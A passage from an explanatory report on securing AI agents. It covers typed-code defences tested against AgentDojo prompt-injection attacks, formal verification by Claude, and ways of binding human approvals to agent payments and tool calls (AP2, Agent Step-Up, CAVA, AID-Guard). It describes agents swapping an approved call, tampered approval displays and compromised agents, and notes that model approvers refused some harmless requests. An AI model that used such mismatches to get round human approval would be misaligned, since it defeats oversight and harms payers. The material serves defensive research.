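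On the customer-service benchmark, LACUNA solved 76% of 392 tasks with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, while an agent that makes ordinary tool calls solved 90%, though Zhao and colleagues call the two "on par". On retail tasks, LACUNA solved 59% and the tool-calling agent 81%, and the compiler rejected 22% of the code the model wrote. A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had only 3% of its code rejected on retail tasks but 89% on telecom tasks. TACIT had shown no such loss, though its tests used other models and a simpler setup. The loss from using typed code therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and on how much it has to write.

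Both systems also ran AgentDojo's tasks, with the following results. CaMeL's figures come from its own paper.

| Model | System | Successful attacks, of 949 | Banking tasks completed | Workspace | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 0 | 53% | 54% | 49% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 0 | 57% | 51% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA | 7 | 63% | 56% | 43% | 64% |
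| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 1 | 63% | 81% | 69% | 74% |
| o4-mini-high | TACIT | 1 | 59% | 53% | 48% | 69% |
| o4-mini-high | LACUNA | 1 | 66% | 56% | 50% | 71% |

Like Progent, LACUNA cannot block an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. If a tool accepts SQL as a string, LACUNA's check would also pass any query sent to it. A function that accepts only a listed measure and region would instead build the semantic layer's restriction into its type.

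### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs are the strongest form of checking, but they have usually required years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the formal verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. People wrote these libraries, but the method works on compiled programs, so it could also apply to code written by a model.

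The project started from *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes, it proceeded as follows:

1. Anthropic turned the expected outcome of each fuzz test into a statement about the compiled program. For every input under 64 megabytes, the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.
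2. Claude wrote a proof of this statement in the proof language Rocq.
3. Rocq's kernel, the small program at its core, checked every step.

Anthropic's project to formally verify existing software with Claude took a few weeks and produced 180 million lines of proof (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Nobody has to read these lines, because the proof assistant's kernel checks them. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026), a Russian news report, adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used XML parser.

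### What the specification leaves out

The specification for these libraries came from fuzz tests that people had already written for another purpose. The project was possible at this scale because nobody had to write a new specification for each library. Reusing the tests also limited what the proofs cover. For example, a library that reads an amount of 1.50 as 150 and exits normally satisfies the specification.

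Anthropic returned to this gap in December with *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), which notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the unstated rules for how it should work, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of having language models look for such bugs, and the simplest worked best. The verification project did go further for one library function. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard.

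The proofs also assume a model of the computer, which covers single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory on RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers use. The x86 processors in most servers are harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers the whole execution of an x86 program on Linux. Because the proof is about the compiled program, a compiler bug cannot invalidate it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that people still have to trust the descriptions of the processor and Linux. Keles recommends dropping the phrase "formally verified software" and always naming the property that was proved.

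The risk grows when a model writes the specification as well as the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by employees of a company that sells verification, collects several examples. In one, researchers gave a model a deliberately wrong step, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct result is 45), and asked it to state the step formally. The model declared *x* to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A proof checker would correctly accept the proof, because the error is in the statement.

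Tolmach and Klaus also cite measurements of how common such faults are. One agent's formal mathematical statements compiled 89.5% of the time but expressed the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. When leading models described real software systems in a formal language, nearly all the descriptions had correct syntax, but their conformance to the actual code was only about 46%. These figures are a reason for a person to review the specification even when a machine has checked the proof.

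Such a review can cover much less text than the proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the software library behind the messaging app Signal. An AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and other agents then worked on the proofs by themselves. The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, so a reviewer has to trust about one line for every 250 lines of proof, though 26,000 lines is still a long document.

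### Generating code from a specification

Developers can also start with the specification and have a model write code to match. The library Verified Garbage (2026) does this for cryptography. Its developers write formal descriptions of each algorithm and of six families of processors. Language models then write the code in assembly, the lowest-level programming language, and a proof shows that the code implements the algorithm as described and that its running time does not reveal secrets. With these guarantees, the developers can let the code become as complicated as speed requires.

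The code that runs is still the model's, so this approach is not rebuilding as defined here, even though it starts from a specification. The closest equivalent to rebuilding is a verified compiler. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved once that it translates every program correctly. Each translation by a model needs its own proof, but a model can handle tasks for which nobody has written a compiler.

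Theorem's *lf-lean* tested how often models succeed at such translations. The models had to translate all 1,276 statements in a logic textbook from one proof language to another and prove each translation faithful. They did this for 97% of the statements without help. People solved six very hard statements in about two working days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that people alone would have needed more than two and a half years of work. These are the company's own figures, and the task suits the method unusually well because the original text supplies the specification, whereas a request such as "total sales by region" has no formal statement of the correct answer.

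Somebody would have to write that statement, and for a single query it might be about as long as the query itself. Proofs are therefore more practical for code that runs many times, including the parsers, serializers and interpreters that both checking and rebuilding depend on. Anthropic's project included one such component, an interpreter for a subset of Python, which the team worked on with a verification tool called Verus.

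### Where a sandbox helps

None of these methods prevents all harm. A well-typed program can still run forever or exhaust memory, and neither TACIT nor LACUNA rules this out. If the agent is allowed to start other programs, those programs run outside the typed language, so the compiler cannot check what they do. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical. A sandbox can also contain the damage when the checker, compiler or interpreter has a flaw, as RestrictedPython did.

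A sandbox around the agent provides little protection when the agent generates SQL, because the database runs the query outside the sandbox. A restricted database account and limits on how long a query may run provide that protection instead.

Nor would a sandbox stop the refund to the wrong customer, since the agent needs access to the payment program.

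## Evidence from payments and approved transactions

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an electrician 80 euros. The agent displays "Pay 80 euros to Rossi Electric" and the user taps "approve", but the call to the bank sends 800 euros to another account. The call may differ from the description the user approved because the agent wrote the two separately, someone tampered with the display, or a program changed the call in transit, as happened to the shell commands described earlier.

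A person's approval is the last safeguard for many agents. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems used some form of approval while running. Banks dealt with mismatched approvals before agents existed, and European law already has a rule about them.

### Linking an approval to a payment

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 covers *strong customer authentication*, in which payers prove their identity in at least two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. Its chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires what it calls *dynamic linking*:

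- The payer must be aware of the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code must be specific to that amount and payee.
- The payment provider may accept the code only for the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
- Any change to either one must invalidate the code.

Under this rule, the bank would have to refuse the 800-euro payment, because the user's code would be valid only for 80 euros to Rossi Electric. Providers must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering, since the code offers little protection if the screen shows a different payment from the one it is linked to.

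The rule covers only the amount and the payee, not what the payer is buying. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the payees, but the text does not require it to specify how much each payee receives.

Security engineers call the broader principle "what you see is what you sign". Kodathala and colleagues note that it fails whenever the display is controlled by someone who benefits from a mismatch between what is shown and what is signed. The usual remedy is to have trusted code generate the display. With agents, the untrusted party is the agent, which often controls the chat window where the user approves its actions.

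### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Several employees had to approve each transfer from the affected wallet with a *digital signature*. This is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can verify with the matching public key.

The employees used a website run by Safe, the wallet software's developer. It showed a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet, but attackers had altered the website's code, and the transaction that reached the employees' signing devices would replace the program controlling the wallet. The devices did not show this in a form the employees could easily understand, so they relied on the website and signed. The attackers then controlled the wallet and emptied it.

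Every signature was valid, and the network executed exactly what the employees had signed. Linking the approval to the transaction did not help, because the display was wrong. Requiring several signers did not help either, because they all relied on the same website.

The Ethereum standard EIP-712 aims to make signing more readable by having people sign named, typed fields instead of an unexplained string of bytes. Safe's transactions already used this format, but one field can hold an encoded call to another program. A device can display that field accurately, and the signer may still not understand what the call will do.

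ERC-7730 addresses this gap by having developers publish a file that specifies how wallets should label and format the parts of a call, such as by showing a token amount with the correct number of decimals. But a wallet can display a call this way only if it has a trustworthy file for the program involved, and the attackers had supplied the program in the Bybit transaction. A device that blocked any transaction it couldn't display this way might have stopped the theft, but one that showed the raw data instead would have left the employees in much the same position.

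The case shows that a false display can lead people to give valid signatures to a transaction they did not intend. It does not test ERC-7730 or show how many employees would have noticed a clear description of the real transaction. The description files are also one more thing that people must trust, since a wrong label would mislead every signer who relied on it.

### Canonical JSON and digests

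To link an approval to a call, software must be able to tell whether two texts describe the same call. These two JSON texts contain the same data:

```json
{"payee": "Rossi Electric", "cents": 8000}
{"cents":8e3,"payee":"Rossi Electric"}
```

RFC 8785 defines a canonical form for JSON. It sorts the fields by name, removes the spaces between them and specifies one way to write each number and string. Both texts above become `{"cents":8000,"payee":"Rossi Electric"}`.

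The software then computes a *digest*, or *hash*, of the canonical text. SHA-256, a common method, turns a text of any length into a code of 64 characters. The same text always produces the same digest, and changing a single character produces a very different one. There is no publicly known practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 digest, so a signature on the digest in effect covers the whole text.

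Canonical JSON removes differences in how the same data is written, but programs can still interpret a value differently. It leaves the string "1.500" from the refund example unchanged, and two programs can still read it as different amounts. RFC 8785 also doesn't apply to objects that repeat a field name. Parsers handle these objects in different ways, so the software should reject them.

Some systems remove more differences than the RFC 8785 standard does. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) gives an example in which three versions of an email call produce the same canonical text and digest. One version has an extra space at the end of the message and an additional field with an empty value, both of which RFC 8785 would preserve. Ignoring the space is probably harmless in an email, but it could matter in a password or a piece of code. If it did, an approval for one version would also cover a call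 that does something different.

### Recording intent in signed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, records what a user has authorized in signed documents called *mandates*. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, defines a checkout mandate for the purchase and a payment mandate for the money. When the user is present, a purchase proceeds as follows:

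1. The shopping agent fills a cart, and the merchant creates and signs a checkout with the items and prices.
2. The agent drafts both mandates. Each contains a digest of the merchant's checkout, which links them to that purchase.
3. A *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary code without a language model, displays the content and signs the mandates once the user approves.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
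5. The merchant confirms that the digest in the checkout mandate matches its own checkout. The payment processor verifies that the payment mandate belongs to the same purchase.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

The agent carries the documents between the other parties, but it can't change the cart without changing the digest. The merchant fulfills the checkout it wrote itself, not a description from the agent. In this respect the design resembles rebuilding, although AP2 allows merchants to use language models too. AP2 requires all verification to run in ordinary code.

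The digest creates a privacy risk because someone who sees it could compute the digests of likely carts and look for a match. AP2 therefore requires merchants to use a type of signature with a random element, which makes the digest of the signed checkout impractical to guess.

Users can also authorize purchases in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes once the price falls below $100. The user signs *open* mandates that contain such conditions and name the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs *closed* mandates for that purchase, and the merchant and the payment company check them against the user's conditions, which serve as the specification.

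Some conditions are hard to state formally. In another of AP2's examples, the user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for at most $1,000. Code can compare the price with the limit, but someone has to define which seats count as close. If the merchant cannot tell whether an order meets the user's conditions, it can ask the user to return and approve the purchase directly.

An agent could also try to use one open mandate for several purchases. Under AP2, agents are not supposed to present a mandate again unless they have received a rejection for the previous attempt. But the specification also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the companies that verify mandates need their own records of which ones an agent has already used.

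Standards for such payments are still developing. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops sign-in standards, announced that it would write specifications for agent payments based on contributions from Google and Mastercard. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, is working on a way to show the parties to a card payment what a consumer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Most existing payment systems were not designed to carry this information. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a commerce protocol that can carry the mandates, requires RFC 8785 for all JSON content.

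### Executing the approved call

AP2 is specific to purchases. Kodathala and colleagues built a more general design, Agent Step-Up, for any tool call that needs a person's approval. Its central component is a *gateway*, a program on a separate computer that the agent can't control:

1. The agent requests a call. The gateway turns it into a canonical description, which includes the tool, every argument, the user and the session.
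2. The gateway writes an approval card from this description. The agent may add an explanation, but the card marks it as untrusted.
3. The gateway computes the description's digest and sends the user's phone a challenge that includes it.
4. If the user approves, a *passkey*, a secret key stored on the phone, signs the challenge.
5. The gateway verifies the signature, marks the approval as used and executes the description that it stored in the first step.

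The gateway never requests the call from the agent again, so the agent cannot substitute a different call after the approval. In the electrician example, the gateway writes the card from the call instead of the agent's description, so the card would show 800 euros and the other account.

This is rebuilding in the sense that trusted code writes the final call. But the description contains all the agent's arguments, so the gateway's policy and the user's decision, not the design, limit what the agent may request.

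A weakness similar to the one in the Bybit case remains. The passkey signs the challenge but doesn't display it, so the user sees only what the approval page shows. An attacker who controlled the page could display one call and have the phone sign another.

Users can also tick a box to allow similar future calls. The gateway then keeps the recipient and account fixed, lets the amount vary up to a limit, and sets an expiry date and a maximum number of uses. Users see fewer prompts, but a careless approval also applies to the later calls.

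### CAVA and the choice of fields

An agent can write the same action in many forms. A coding agent might publish code with a plain shell command, the same command run inside another shell, or a tool call. If an approval covers only the exact text of one form, the other forms need new approvals, and a rule that blocks one form may miss the others.

*CAVA* (Wang, 2026) reduces each call to a standard set of fields, including the tool, the operation, the risk category, the affected systems, the target and whether the action is reversible. It computes a digest of selected fields and attaches the approval to that digest. Two texts with the same digest count as the same action.

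The choice of fields therefore determines what the approval covers. Wang's reference list has no field for an amount, so a developer who uses CAVA for payments would have to add one or record the amount in the general metadata field, and make sure the digest includes it. Otherwise, approval for a payment of 80 euros would also cover one of 800. If the digest includes too much, harmless differences require new approvals.

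CAVA is also closer to checking than the gateway design. It derives a description of the call for use in the approval, but it does not write a new call from that description. If CAVA and the executor interpret the original call differently, the approval may describe an action that never takes place. Wang acknowledges that the method is only as good as the parsers that produce the descriptions.

On Wang's own benchmark of 96 scenarios and 384 variants, CAVA scored perfectly on all nine measures. Two simple methods, one that compared raw text and one that used the first word of a command, scored zero on most of them. But the individual tests were small. The test for recognizing equivalent actions used 12 variants, and the one for risky patterns used six cases. Wang works for a company that sells a product based on CAVA and has not published the product's parsers. Wang presents the scores as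 evidence about this benchmark only.

### AID-Guard and the number of payments

A correctly approved payment can still go wrong if the bank makes it twice. Suppose the agent asks the bank to pay the electrician and gets no reply. The bank may have paid and its reply may have been lost, so if the agent tries again, the bank may pay a second time. If the agent asks for a new approval instead, the first request may only have been delayed, and the bank may carry out both.

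*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) keeps an approval in force until its outcome is known. A trusted screen displays every field that affects what the agent may do, and the user signs the approved plan. The system then reserves the approval for a single request. Just before sending that request, the system checks that it exactly matches the approved one and that the relevant records have not changed.

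If no reply arrives, the approval stays reserved. The system allows a replacement request only after the payment provider confirms that the first request had no effect and guarantees that it can't take effect later. If the provider offers no such guarantee, the system does not retry, and a person may have to find out what happened.

In 210 trials with the test version of the payment service Stripe, every outcome matched the researchers' prediction. Each trial that should have created a payment created exactly one. Tong and colleagues also submitted 44 harmful requests directly, as a fully compromised agent might. AID-Guard blocked all of them and allowed 44 matching legitimate requests. These tests support the design for the providers and failures the researchers tried. AID-Guard's security argument is a proof sketch, and its guarantee covers only requests that pass through the system.

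Exact approvals made agents much less useful. On ordinary AgentDojo tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 41 of 48 runs without AID-Guard and 20 with it, while Qwen3 Max dropped from 42 to 25. In most of the additional failures, the agent had called an approved tool with arguments that differed from the approved ones. The researchers then compared three forms of approval in a new set of runs:

| What the approval allows | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen3 Max |
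|---|---|---|
| One exact call | 12 of 48 | 17 of 48 |
| One call that fits a typed template | 14 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Up to three calls that fit a typed template | 22 of 48 | 26 of 48 |

No attack succeeded with any of the three, which suggests that developers can relax exact approvals somewhat. But DeepSeek's result for exact calls fell from 20 to 12 between the two sets of runs, so chance may explain part of the differences. AID-Guard also slowed a typical call from 2.9 seconds to 6.8.

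### Changes beyond the approved call

An approved call can run exactly as written and still cause something that nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. A database *trigger*, a rule that runs automatically after certain changes, then adds a notification. The call reports success, but the approval covered only the invoice.

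The EffectMatch system has the application list the permitted changes in advance. It runs the call inside a database transaction, compares the actual changes with the list and cancels the transaction if they differ. On 12 business tasks, it accepted all the correct runs and rejected all 39 combinations of a task and a fault, each tried three times.

This method works best when the system can inspect changes before they become permanent. If a payment has already reached another company, EffectMatch cannot reverse it. It can only stop the agent from continuing as if everything had gone to plan.

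### What is unknown about human approvers

Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that analyzes security protocols, to prove that their gateway executes only calls that the user approved. The proof assumes that the user decides from the trusted part of the card instead of the agent's explanation, that only the phone's owner registers its first passkey, and that the approval page displays the call that the phone signs. When the researchers removed any one assumption, Tamarin found a way for the guarantee to fail.

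Engineers can work on the registration process and the approval page, but the first assumption is about how people behave. A user who reads only the agent's explanation may believe they approved something else, even though the signature covers the correct call. A proof about the software cannot establish how often this happens.

The researchers also tested 15 language models as automated approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when the agent wrote the display and 98% when the display was generated from the call. They also refused 16% of harmless near misses, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. This result is relevant to systems that use a model to approve calls, but it is not evidence about people. A model reads the whole display every time, whereas a person may be tired, in a hurry or looking at a small screen.

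The study's simulated people do not fill this gap. One of them approved without reading 30% of the time, but the researchers chose that rate, and no real people took part. Tong and colleagues also leave user studies for future work. Their main tests used the benchmark's correct calls as the approved plan, so they measured how well AID-Guard enforces a good approval, not how often users give one.

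A useful experiment would ask people to approve or refuse many ordinary calls and an occasional wrong one. It could measure how often they notice a changed payee, how that rate varies with the number of approval prompts, and how many legitimate payments they refuse.

### Accurate displays of bad payments

Even an attentive user can approve a bad payment. A fraudster might send a convincing invoice for work that nobody did. The agent displays the correct amount and payee, the user signs, and the bank pays that amount to that payee. As Wang writes about CAVA's records, "A correctly attested action can still be a bad decision." The refund to the wrong customer is a similar case.

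As with that refund, catching such a payment requires information from outside the transaction. The European Union's planned payment reform adds some checks of this kind. According to RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users*, payment providers will have to check that the payee's name matches the account identifier and decline the payment if it doesn't. They will also have to assess the risk of transactions, and providers without robust fraud prevention will have to cover customers' losses in full.

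Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors approved the agreement in April 2026. The law firm Dudkowiak expects most of the new rules to apply 21 months after they enter into force and the name checks after 27, so the checks are unlikely to apply before late 2028. The checks would stop a payment to an account in another name, but not one to a fraudster who uses their own name on a false invoice.

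After a bad payment, AP2's signed mandates and receipts can still provide evidence of what the user approved and what the merchant agreed to sell. The specification leaves it to others to decide who bears the loss.
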